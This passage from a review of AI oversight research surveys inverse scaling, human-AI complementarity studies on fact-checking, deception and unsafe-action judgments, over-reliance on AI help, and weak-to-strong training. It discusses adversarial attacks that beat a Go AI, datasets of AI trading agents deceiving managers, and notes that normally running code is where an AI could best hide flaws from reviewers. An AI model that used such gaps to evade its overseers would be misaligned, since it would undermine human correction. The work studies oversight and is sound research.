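Many of the trends reversed in a larger model. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, repeated the 11 tasks with PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As size increased, performance still declined on four tasks, but it fell and then rose on six and improved throughout on one. When Wei and colleagues added a single worked example to the prompt, performance no longer declined steadily on any of those four tasks, but the largest model was often still no better than the smallest.

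Wei and colleagues suggested that each task contains an easier task that distracts from the real one. In their explanation, small models guess because they can do neither task, medium-sized models do the easier task well, and only the largest can ignore it. If they are right, a small model's lead over a larger one is often less useful than it looks. A model that guesses will get about half of a set of two-choice questions right and beat a larger model that does the easier task every time, but its guesses contain no information about which answer is correct.

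More recent comparisons use ordinary benchmarks instead of tasks that people designed to expose failures. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, gave 29,386 questions to 19 models that handle both images and text. They compared models within the same family, one category of question at a time, and counted a case of inverse scaling when the smaller model was ahead by at least five questions. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. Some of the gaps were large. On a jigsaw task with 150 questions, a model with four billion parameters scored 84%, while a relative with 30 billion scored 60%. (The larger model uses only about three billion of its parameters at a time, which may explain part of the gap.)

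The exceptions became rarer as the difference in size grew. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest models in each family with more than two sizes, the smaller one led in 9 of 666 comparisons, or 1.4%. In one family, which ranged from one billion to 241 billion parameters, the smallest model never led. Zhong and colleagues found that wider gaps usually brought more reversed items, but the two results are compatible because a much larger model can do worse on a few more individual items and still score higher in almost every category.

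Some of the 375 cases are probably due to luck. Only 133 pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance, even before any correction for the number of comparisons. Bad labels explain less than luck does. Three of the researchers checked 127 questions that only the smaller model had answered correctly, and the majority judged that the larger model had made a real error on 84% of them.

Asking both models to reason step by step can reduce the smaller model's lead. When Saxena and colleagues did this, the smaller model kept its lead of at least five questions in 96 of the 375 cases, and the larger model recovered 43.5% of the questions it had lost. However, the smaller model's accuracy fell in 251 cases, which explains some of the change.

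*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) found a larger effect with text-only models. Small models beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems, or 7.7%. When Hakim reran those problems with seven models, the small ones led by 44 points. Asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points and cut the lead to 15. Hakim attributes the original failures to long-winded answers that introduce mistakes. That may be true, but Hakim chose these problems because the large models had done badly on them, so almost any change of wording would probably have recovered some accuracy.

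A supervisor far smaller than its student is therefore weaker on nearly every task, though it does better on a small share of individual items. Those items are less useful to an overseer than their number suggests. If a large model gets a question right once someone asks it to be brief or to reason in steps, it already had the ability, and the small model's label adds nothing that a better prompt wouldn't.

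### How researchers measure a jagged profile

Differences between people and AI are larger and easier to describe. They are usually called "jagged", a term that Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026), in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, trace to the "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on AI and office work. Two tasks that seem equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides of this frontier, so that AI help improves the work on one and damages it on the other. Lee and colleagues use a later definition from Morris and colleagues (2026), who call AI jagged if it is better than people at some aspects of a task and worse at others.

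Under that definition, the profile depends on which people the researchers choose for comparison. A system may have a jagged profile compared with graduate students but be uniformly stronger than people with no training in the subject.

Researchers have used two main kinds of test to compare people with AI. One is to collect tasks that people find easy and look for those on which AI fails. This can show that people have some advantages, but not how common they are, since the researchers went looking for them. The other is to give people and AI the same piece of work and compare what each notices. This is closer to oversight, but much harder to score.

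### ARC-AGI-3: a lead that shrank within months

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, belongs to the first kind. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so a player has to work out by trial what each action does and what the goal is. The score depends on both the share of environments solved and the number of actions the player needs.

People can solve every environment in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it in March, reported a best AI score of 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

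The September figure comes from the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. On the same day, the Foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context, and the model scored 99.9%. The standard score is the fair one for comparing models, but a developer who wanted the best performance would use the second harness, with which the model had almost closed the gap with people. Much of the remaining human lead seems to have depended on how the software handled a long interaction, which developers can change without training a new model.

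The benchmark's designers wanted environments that people could solve and AI systems couldn't, so the human lead was close to its maximum on the day of release. The lead then fell fast, and an overseer who relied on this kind of skill in March would have had much less of an edge by September. This doesn't mean that people are losing every advantage at the same rate.

### Go: a weakness that survived repair

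Some weaknesses last much longer. Go programs have been stronger than the best human players for years, yet in 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who had no help from a computer during play, had won 14 of 15 games against one of the top programs.

Pelrine had learned the method from a computer search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, had trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. It let KataGo surround one of its groups with a large loop of stones, then surrounded the loop. KataGo treated the loop as safe until it was too late to save it. People could understand this plan and carry it out themselves.

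Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, then tried three defenses: a version of KataGo trained on hand-built examples of the trap, a program trained repeatedly against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same loop.

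The doomed loop is a clear example of opportunity for an overseer, because a person who knows the pattern judges the position correctly and a far stronger player doesn't. But people hadn't found the pattern in years of playing against such programs. Finding it took a search that could play KataGo as many times as needed, with the rules of Go determining who won. Developers could run similar searches on an AI system and teach the results to its overseers, who would then know which topics to probe. This would be harder for questions such as whether a research plan is sound, because there are no fixed rules for determining when the search has found a mistake.

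### Human and AI reviewers of the same work

Lee and colleagues used the second kind of test on 72 statistics projects from a graduate course at the University of Michigan. In these projects, students fitted models of hidden processes, such as the spread of a disease, to real data. About five students had reviewed each project, and the course instructor had checked their comments and combined them into one review. In April and May 2026, Lee and colleagues had four AI agents review the same projects. All four used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could read and run the code, but they had different instructions.

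The agents independently found between 32% and 36% of the problems the human reviewers had raised. Checklists and course notes changed the kinds of problems an agent reported but did not clearly increase this overlap. Most of the agents' findings did not appear in the human reviews. The agent without extra instructions listed six or seven major problems per project that no human reviewer had mentioned.

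The agents were good at finding code that ran without errors but computed the wrong thing. In one project, the students' code made the rate at which people lost immunity depend on the number of infected people instead of the number who had recovered. All four agents noticed this, but the human reviewers didn't. Lee and colleagues say that human reviewers typically don't read and run the source code, so some of the agents' lead may reflect effort more than ability.

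All four agents missed 271 problems that people had raised, or nearly four per project:

| What the human reviewers noticed | Problems missed by all four agents |
|---|---|
| Weak argument, unclear motivation, or conclusions that didn't follow | 79 |
| Wrong interpretation of a statistical or scientific result | 77 |
| Poor figures, tables or notation | 60 |
| A specific change that would fix the model | 40 |
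| Knowledge of the subject or the data | 15 |

For example, an agent could check whether the students had computed a curve correctly, but not whether they had understood what a flat curve implied for their question.

The low overlap alone is weak evidence of different abilities. Two groups of human reviewers would also disagree about what to mention, and Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI feedback on journal papers overlapped with human reviews about as much as human reviews overlapped with each other. The agents could also make at most 15 points per review, so they may have noticed some of the 271 problems and left them out. The difference in the kinds of problem is stronger evidence, because random disagreement wouldn't separate coding errors from errors of interpretation. However, AI systems did much of the matching and sorting. When the researchers scored the matches themselves,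 they judged 75% clearly correct and 7% incorrect, with the rest open to dispute. They verified only some of the agents' findings in detail, so an unknown share of the rest may be false alarms.

### Whether people lead where oversight needs it

These results don't support a single forecast of how long human advantages will last. The human lead on ARC-AGI-3 mostly disappeared in six months, and several of the contest tasks that larger models failed became easier for a still larger one. The weakness in Go remained after three attempts to remove it. A fixed public test gives developers a clear target, so a human lead on it probably won't last long. A blind spot can last longer if ordinary use rarely exposes it, or if fixing one version leaves others. Lee and colleagues expect the boundary in peer review to move as models improve, and their result covers only one model.

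People's advantages also differ in how much they help an overseer. Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game is useful when an AI does something entirely new, but most oversight is judging a piece of work. The peer-review findings are more relevant because an overseer must judge whether an AI's conclusions follow from its evidence and whether it answered the right question. People noticed many problems of this kind that the agents missed, and a small model that is only a weaker version of its student would be unlikely to notice them. Experiments with small models therefore probably understate how much people can help find such problems.

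However, the human reviewers missed the most flaws in code that runs normally, which is a better place for an AI to hide a flaw than a badly argued conclusion. They might have caught more if they had run the code or had an AI reviewer's list to check, but a person who reads only the finished report has little chance of finding such a flaw. Whether people correctly judge the items that AI gets wrong also depends on how correlated their errors are, and measuring that requires both to rate the same items.

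## People and AI rating the same items

Three studies have collected judgments from people and AI systems on the same items, which makes it possible to count the cases where only the people were right. Rishub Jain led or co-led all three, and they share many methods.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied fact-checking. Each of its 1,918 items was a sentence from a reply that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to a real user, and the task was to decide whether it was accurate. Trained fact-checkers supplied the answer key. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 items from nine sources, ranging from graduate-level science questions to conversations in which an AI assistant might be manipulating the user. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957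 items chosen for their relevance to safety. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction.

All three studies used raters from Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, who weren't selected for expertise in the subjects. Several people rated each item independently, and the most common answer counted as the human answer. Voting makes a group more accurate than its typical member. In the fact-checking study, the average rater got 75.1% of the sentences right, while the most common answer was right for 80.6%. The AI answers also came from votes over repeated attempts by the same model.

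| Study | Items compared | AI system | AI accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 1,918 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned to check facts with a search engine | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| Nine mixed sources | 952 | GPT-5-mini | 68.9% | 49.9% |
| Safety-related tasks | 3,957 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.3% | 62.5% |

Xu and colleagues collected answers from 420 raters but used only some of the items in their comparison. They dropped one source on which GPT-5-mini scored 98.3%, then set aside 40% of the remaining items for tuning their methods.

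### How far human and AI errors overlap

In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items. In the study by Shi and colleagues, which had 416 raters, the figure was 12.7%. An oracle router, which always picks the right answer if either the people or the AI gave it, would therefore have been right on about 78% of the items in both studies.

The opportunity of 12.7% lies between two extremes. It would have been zero if people had been right only where Sonnet was right. If their errors had been independent of Sonnet's, people would have been right on 62.5% of the 34.7% of items that Sonnet got wrong, or 21.7% of all items.

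| | Right only where Sonnet is right | Measured | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62.5% | 49.8% | 40.8% |
| Opportunity (only people right) | 0% | 12.7% | 21.7% |
| Risk (only Sonnet right) | 2.8% | 15.5% | 24.5% |
| Both wrong | 34.7% | 22.0% | 13.0% |
| Oracle router | 65.3% | 78.0% | 87.0% |

The people in this study were clearly not a uniformly weaker version of the AI, but their errors were far from independent of the AI's. The measured opportunity is 59% of what independent errors would have given. In the study by Xu and colleagues, it was 8.9%, which is 57% of the 15.5% that independence would have given. These two percentages may be close by coincidence, since the tasks were so different. Still, anyone who estimates opportunity from accuracies alone should probably reduce the estimate substantially.

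Shi and colleagues also measured error correlation with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two judges' errors are independent and 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly the same items. On the 3,163 items they kept for testing, phi was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two frontier models, Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

This comparison is unusually well matched because Gemini and the human raters were almost equally accurate on those items, at 64.9% and 64.6%. Sonnet alone scored 67.0%. Perfect routing between Sonnet and Gemini would have raised accuracy to 74.9%, and perfect routing between Sonnet and people to 79.1%. People could therefore correct Sonnet on 12.1% of all the items, while Gemini could correct it on only 7.9%. People also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

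Neither model in that pair was small, so the 0.60 doesn't measure how much a weak supervisor's errors overlap with its strong student's. Shi and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, but compared it only with people, who were more accurate on five of the eight datasets. A small supervisor and its student usually have more in common than Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different developers. The supervisor is therefore probably right on few of the items its student gets wrong, as the comparisons of small and large models in the previous section also suggest.

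Researchers who measure that missing pair will need more than phi. Suppose a small model is right on 30% of items and a large model is right on 67%, including every item the small model gets right. The small model offers no opportunity, because it is never right where the large model is wrong. Yet phi is only 0.46, because the large model is right on so many other items. Phi is a fair basis for comparing people with Gemini only because their accuracies were so close. For judges of very different ability, researchers should report the opportunity itself.

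### The errors that only people caught

Some of the difference between 0.41 and 0.60 may be due to chance, which also made two copies of BERT-Large disagree. Three people supplied each human answer, and another three might have answered differently.

Luck can't explain all of the disagreements, because many of them follow a pattern. In one dataset that Shi and colleagues used, an AI trading agent sends its manager messages explaining why it bought some shares. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest messages deceptive when people judged them correctly, while people made the opposite mistake on only two. In another dataset, people correctly refused 48 unsafe household tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted.

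Some of these patterns reflect people's greater caution more than better judgment. On safe household tasks, the advantage reversed. Sonnet correctly accepted 15 tasks that people refused, and people correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused. People were generally more likely to refuse. That is useful if an unsafe action does more harm than an unnecessary refusal, but a developer could get some of the same benefit by telling Sonnet to be more careful.

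A better prompt might make other corrections unnecessary. In CulturalBench, a dataset about everyday customs in different countries, the judge marks each of four proposed answers true or false. Exactly one answer is true in 1,141 of the 1,227 questions. When Sonnet marked exactly one answer true, it alone was right on 133 questions and people alone on 20. When it marked more than one true, people alone were right on 96 questions and Sonnet alone on 23. Those 96 questions make up almost a fifth of all the cases in which people could have corrected Sonnet. Sonnet might get many of them right without human help if it were told that usually only one answer is true.

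The conversations and agent records that Xu and colleagues examined offer better evidence of a real difference in skill. People were good at noticing social manipulation and everyday fraud, while GPT-5-mini was better at noticing technical threats and sabotage inside routine operations. This fits the idea that people have learned some things from experience that the model hasn't learned from text, though the pattern rests on the researchers' own reading of a few hundred items.

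Mistakes in the answer key could also distort the count. When the key is wrong, an item counts as an opportunity if people agree with the key and the AI gives the right answer. Shi and colleagues required the labels in each dataset to be at least 90% accurate, but an opportunity of 12.7% is not much larger than the 10% error rate this allows. They found one agent record in which the AI had correctly described a data leak that appeared to be marked as innocent in the key. In the dataset of preferences between two replies, their raters didn't see the earlier conversation that the original users had seen.

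### Routing by confidence

Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence to decide whether to accept its verdict or the human verdict on each sentence. They ran their AI fact-checker 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and measured confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the most common verdict. If that share was 62% or lower, they used the human verdict.

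This rule sent 280 sentences to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of them and the human vote on 71.3%, so accuracy on the full set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. This is complementarity in the strict sense, because people improved the result even though they were less accurate than the AI overall. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold from among those that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller.

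The rule worked because the AI's accuracy fell much further than people's on the sentences where the AI had low confidence. But in the study by Xu and colleagues, low-confidence items were mostly hard for people and the AI alike. On the 122 test items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it got 37.7% right and the human vote got 35.2%. Their best rule raised accuracy on the full test set from 68.9% to 69.3%, and their rules generally kept the AI's answer on 93–99% of items.

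Even that small gain is uncertain. Xu and colleagues estimated the statistical power of their test at 5.4%, so if the true gain were 0.4 points, a study of this size would detect it about one time in 20, roughly the same as the test's false positive rate. The result is therefore weak evidence for a benefit, but it makes a large benefit from these rules unlikely.

Routing should have been easier in the study by Shi and colleagues than in the one by Xu and colleagues, because people and the AI were almost equally accurate. The risk was 15.5% and the opportunity was 12.7%, so a selector would have needed to be only about 1.2 times as likely to side with people when only they were right as when only the AI was right. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the risk was 27.9%, and the selector would have needed to be about 3.1 times as likely.

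Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–AI pairing. Even when they used the test results to choose the best routing rule for each combination, the chosen rules averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Some rules helped a little. On the pooled test items, accepting whichever of Sonnet or the unassisted raters had the more consistent answers scored 0.9 points above Sonnet alone, but perfect routing would have scored 12.1 points above it.

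On the household-robot tasks, always trusting people would have been more accurate than routing by the consistency rule. People got 84.7% of the test items right, Sonnet got 78.3%, and the rule got 79.3%. Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer in all five of its attempts, and the rule broke ties in the AI's favor, so it overrode 39 correct human refusals of unsafe tasks.

Confident errors like these are a particular problem for oversight. On the three datasets where Xu and colleagues looked for deception, GPT-5-mini was no more likely to have high confidence when it was right than when it was wrong. Calibration can't fix this because it rescales the confidence scores without identifying which answers are wrong. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the consistency rule and a router that judged only the wording of the question both missed the same 59% of human corrections on the unsafe-action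 and deception datasets, compared with only 3–4% on the other datasets.

The router that judged the wording used rules based on the earlier study. For example, they sent simple factual lookups and signs of social manipulation to people, and long technical records to the AI. On average, the router scored about one point below the AI alone, not a significant difference. The human strengths that Xu and colleagues described apparently didn't carry over to the new items in a form that a general rule could use. Shi and colleagues also trained routers on Qwen's internal states, which can contain signs of uncertainty that its answers don't show. These routers helped on some datasets, but on others they did worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

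### Help that made raters agree with the AI

The other way to use the opportunity is to show people something from the AI and let them make the final decision. Several kinds of help made the raters more accurate, but mostly on items the AI already had right, so the gains add little to a system that could have used the AI's answer anyway.

Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help on sentences where their AI had low confidence. Showing raters the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised individual accuracy from about 71% to 86% when the verdict was right, but significantly reduced it when the verdict was wrong. These gains and losses roughly canceled out. The losses reflect over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's suggestion when it would have been better to ignore it.

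The best kind of help showed raters only the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's conclusions. With this help, raters were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right, up from 71.3% without help. When the AI was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference small enough to be chance. A web page that the AI found may be useful even if the AI misread it. In a larger follow-up with this kind of help, routing reached 91.3% on the full set, two points above routing to unassisted people.

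Practice probably explains part of those two points. Raters from earlier rounds could take part in the follow-up, and in a later round the average unassisted rater got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first. Routing to these more practiced raters without any help reached 90.3%. Showing them the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and also showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. So whether a kind of help is useful depends on the raters' skill, and a design that helps beginners may need to change as they improve.

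Xu and colleagues showed raters the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the low-confidence items, average individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant. This help didn't reduce raters' ability to correct the AI, but there was no clear evidence of an improvement.

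Shi and colleagues tried to limit over-reliance on AI by showing raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order and hiding its confidence in each. They also tested having Gemini split a question into parts, fill in those where its confidence was high and leave the rest to the rater.

| Kind of help | Human accuracy on all items | Human accuracy where the helping model's own answer was wrong |
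|---|---|---|
| Several possible answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% without help, 61.7% with it | 36.7% without help, 20.6% with it |
| Question split into parts (Gemini) | 62.5% without help, 64.5% with it | 36.2% without help, 21.8% with it |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the share of AI errors that people corrected fell by two fifths or more. People corrected Sonnet on about 7% of items, down from 12.7%, and Gemini on about 8%, down from 13.2%. A person who has adopted the AI's mistakes adds little more than a uniformly weaker model would, even if their overall accuracy has gone up.

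The raters often had the correct answer among their options. On the deception dataset, when Sonnet preferred a wrong answer but the list included the correct one, only 11% of the people who picked from the list chose the correct answer. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its explanations probably made the wrong answer more convincing. In one example, a trading agent told its manager about an insider's tip, and three unassisted raters correctly called the message honest. Three others saw Sonnet's arguments for both answers and all called the message deceptive, though they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

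The method that split questions into parts often left people little to do. On CulturalBench, the AI had filled in 96% of the parts before the rater began. When Xu and colleagues applied an earlier version to records of possible deception, the AI wrote questions about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. People who used it got none of the 17 low-confidence deception items right. Shi and colleagues had the AI explain how each part related to the original question, and the method no longer failed in this way.

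The drops from 36.7% to 20.6% and from 36.2% to 21.8% may not be entirely due to the help. Shi and colleagues collected ratings for each condition in separate Prolific studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random. The groups also differed greatly in size. On the household-robot tasks, 11 people worked without help and 43 used the split questions, so a few unusually careful people could have made the unassisted group look better. The models also couldn't search the web when they helped raters, though they could when they answered some of the same factual questions alone.

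Shi and colleagues corrected two problems in their data that show how sensitive these comparisons are to data errors. Some unassisted items had included extra ratings from before the study's platform existed, and counting more ratings in the vote made unassisted people look more accurate. Their software had also discarded about a quarter of the unassisted answers to CulturalBench because of formatting, which had produced most of the apparent benefit of splitting up questions.

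The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of these drops. Jain and colleagues also found over-reliance with different people, a different model and a more careful design, in which separate groups from the same pool of raters worked over the same period. They found no sign of it when people saw evidence without a verdict, so the cause seems to be the AI's conclusions and arguments more than AI help in general.

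### Selected tasks and lay raters

Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which AI does badly, so the opportunity of 12.7% isn't an estimate for oversight in general. The opportunity can't be larger than the AI's error rate. They reviewed more than 40 existing test sets and looked for ones on which a screening model scored below 70%. This excluded a test of spotting backdoors in code, on which the model scored 95.8%. If people corrected 36.7% of the model's errors on that test, the opportunity would be only about 1.5%. The tasks were chosen to be hard for models but not necessarily for people, which may also have helped people in the comparison with Gemini.

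Xu and colleagues chose their tasks with almost the opposite bias. They looked for evidence that AI was well ahead of ordinary people on much of the material, which helps to explain the gap of 19 points. Their 8.9% and the later 12.7% therefore don't show whether human opportunity is growing or shrinking. That opportunity will depend on how often the AI is wrong on the work that people actually oversee, and developers will probably reserve human attention for work they don't yet trust the AI to do.

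Some raters in the "unassisted" groups may have had help from an AI. Xu and colleagues allowed people to use other AI tools but not to rely on them exclusively. Shi and colleagues banned outside help for the household-robot tasks, but most of their other instructions didn't mention web searches, and they don't know what people used. If raters consulted a chatbot, their errors would have looked more like AI errors, so the measured opportunity may understate what people could offer on their own.

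The largest gap in this evidence is that it includes no expert raters. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the raters that Xu and colleagues hired scored 44.3% and GPT-5-mini scored 68.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers advanced academic subjects, the raters scored 12.5% and GPT-5-mini scored 19.3%. A low opportunity on those questions is therefore a finding about laypeople, and Xu and colleagues say that using experts could change the results considerably.

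In the study by Shi and colleagues, the opportunity would have risen from 12.7% to about 21% if experts had corrected 60% of Sonnet's errors. The fact-checking study gives an upper limit because its answer key was the majority verdict of trained raters, which was therefore right on all of the 12.3% of sentences that the AI got wrong. A single expert would correct fewer of those errors, and on tasks at the limits of human knowledge, experts and AI may fail on many of the same items.

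Experts would still need a good router, and probably a better one than lay raters need, because their time is more expensive. It isn't clear whether they would over-rely on the AI less. They may find it easier to spot a bad argument, but the practiced raters in the study by Jain and colleagues did worse when they saw the AI's verdict, even though they had become much better at the task.

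## Training experiments with small models as labelers

In theory, a student should learn the supervisor's mistakes that are easy to fit, but not the others. Small models are convenient for testing this because researchers can change which mistakes a labeler makes while keeping its accuracy the same, which is hard to do with people.

### How students pick up mistakes

Burns and colleagues measured copying by agreement, the share of test items on which the student and the supervisor give the same answer. If each item has two possible answers and the supervisor is right on 70% of them, a perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 70%. A student that agrees with it on 80% must share its mistakes on at least 10% of the items. In these experiments, agreement was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students shared many of the supervisor's mistakes.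 Some of these mistakes may not have been copied, since a student fine-tuned on true labels would also get some of the same items wrong.

Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. This surprised Burns and colleagues, who had expected larger students to be better at reproducing the labels they were trained on. They suggested that a pretrained model has trouble fitting another model's errors when training data are limited. At least part of the trend may occur simply because larger students know more right answers. When an item has only two possible answers, a student that doesn't repeat the supervisor's mistake has given the right answer. The trend therefore doesn't rule out that a large student could learn the mistakes of a more predictable supervisor.

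Copying can also increase during training. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had gone through all the labels once. The student was probably learning the kinds of errors the supervisor made, since it couldn't have memorized labels it hadn't yet seen. To measure how much accuracy this lost, Burns and colleagues stopped training when the student did best on the true labels. On the text classification tasks, this raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end, and by about 0.10 compared with stopping when the student best matched the weak labels. On the reward modeling task, the gain was about 0.05. They described using the true labels this way as cheating, because a developer who has to rely on weak labels doesn't have true ones to decide when to stop.

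A more realistic option is to train the student partly on its own answers. Burns and colleagues trained it toward a blend of the supervisor's label and the student's current answer, the latter rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no. For the largest students, their own answers eventually made up 75% of the blend. If the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student leans toward yes, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which favors the student's answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

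The training method behind some of the best small-model results works when the student is usually right in its disagreements with the supervisor. It would also favor the student's answer over that of a person who had knowledge the student lacked, so it could waste much of what human supervisors can contribute.

The research group EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with a Qwen supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama student of 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The two models come from different developers, so the effect doesn't require the supervisor to be a smaller version of the student.

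Attempts to reduce copying went less well. Blending in the student's own answers improved results on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was small enough to be due to chance. Training a fresh copy of the student on the first copy's answers did not consistently help. Dropping the labels that a simple classifier disputed, usually about a tenth of them, generally made results worse. EleutherAI concluded that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks, but cautioned that larger models may behave differently.

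### Equally accurate labels with different mistakes

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the labelers' mistakes. To isolate it, Burns and colleagues built artificial supervisors, described in an appendix.

The first experiment tested a case in which the student could copy its supervisor perfectly. The student was a simple linear classifier that used all the numbers in a mid-sized model's representation of each question in a science dataset. Each supervisor was the same kind of classifier but used only some of those numbers. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with true labels and then labeled 13,000 more. The student was barely more accurate than its supervisors, and it agreed with them much more often than they were right.

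The researchers then replaced these labels with true ones and flipped enough at random to give the same error rates. The student was now much more accurate than its labels, because it could not predict which ones would be wrong. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of one of the restricted classifiers. The random mistakes averaged out but the classifier's systematic ones remained, so the student recovered only to roughly the classifier's own accuracy.

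In a broader comparison on the text classification datasets, Burns and colleagues started from the true labels and flipped enough of them to match a real weak model's error rate. They chose which labels to flip in five ways:

- at random
- on the longest items
- on the shortest items
- on the items where a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- on the items that this strong model got right with the most confidence

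The error rates were identical, but the students' results varied widely. With labels from a real small model, the student often improved for a while and then started to learn that model's errors. It learned the errors on long items much faster. When the label errors were random, the student often kept improving throughout training.

The supervisor that is wrong about long items comes closest to a human rater with a habit such as marking long, confident answers as correct. Such a rater is still right about the long answers that are correct, while this supervisor is wrong about every item above a certain length. But a student can learn either pattern from a few examples, which is probably what matters most for whether it copies the errors.

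In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added to every prompt a sentence giving the supervisor's verdict and asking the student what it thought. The student could then reproduce the labels just by repeating that verdict.

| Average PGR | Ordinary prompts | Prompts containing the supervisor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Training that blends in the student's own answers | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

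Almost all of the improvement over the supervisor disappeared, even though the labels were exactly as accurate as before. A strong model trained on human ratings would have to predict each verdict instead of reading it, and would do so imperfectly. If people's mistakes are easier to predict than a small model's, PGR with human labels should lie between the values in the two columns. That range is too wide to be a very useful forecast, but it shows how much a result can drop when only the ease of imitation changes.

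Later work supports the general point, mostly through theory and simulation. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example in which two sets of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest mistakes. In a simulated group of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai also proved that a developer generally can't determine which supervisor a student should learn from using unlabeled data alone, however much is available, and needs some true labels. They left open whether real supervisors behave like the simulated ones.

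*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) deals with mistakes that look more like human prejudice. Misleading correlations, such as ones tied to demographic groups, affect both the supervisor and the data it labels. The proposed remedy is to retrain the student on the items where it is most confident. This should help if the student is unsure about the items the bias affects, but a student that has learned the bias thoroughly may be confident about those items too.

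### A student that had never seen the answers

In their test for pretraining leakage, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet label 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into a thousand categories. The students were two DINO models, which had never seen the category names. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained only a final linear layer on AlexNet's labels. They tested the students on another 10,000 photographs.

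| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling with true labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker DINO model | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| Stronger DINO model | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students beat AlexNet, so weak labels can elicit knowledge that a model has never seen put into words. The stronger student gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy the student was capable of, and finished nearly 11 points short.

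This only partly answers the worry about leakage. Training just the final layer limits how closely a student can copy AlexNet, which makes improvement easier to get. The DINO models also had no earlier exposure to AlexNet's errors. The photograph experiment removes the human examples, and the experiment with verdicts in the prompt makes imitation easy. Supervising a future system might involve both conditions, but neither experiment combines them.

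### What the supervisor knows that its student doesn't

So far, the supervisor's errors have appeared only as something for the student to avoid. But a supervisor that errs on different items from its student also has something to teach it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score for how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. In its simple form, the score is

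$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

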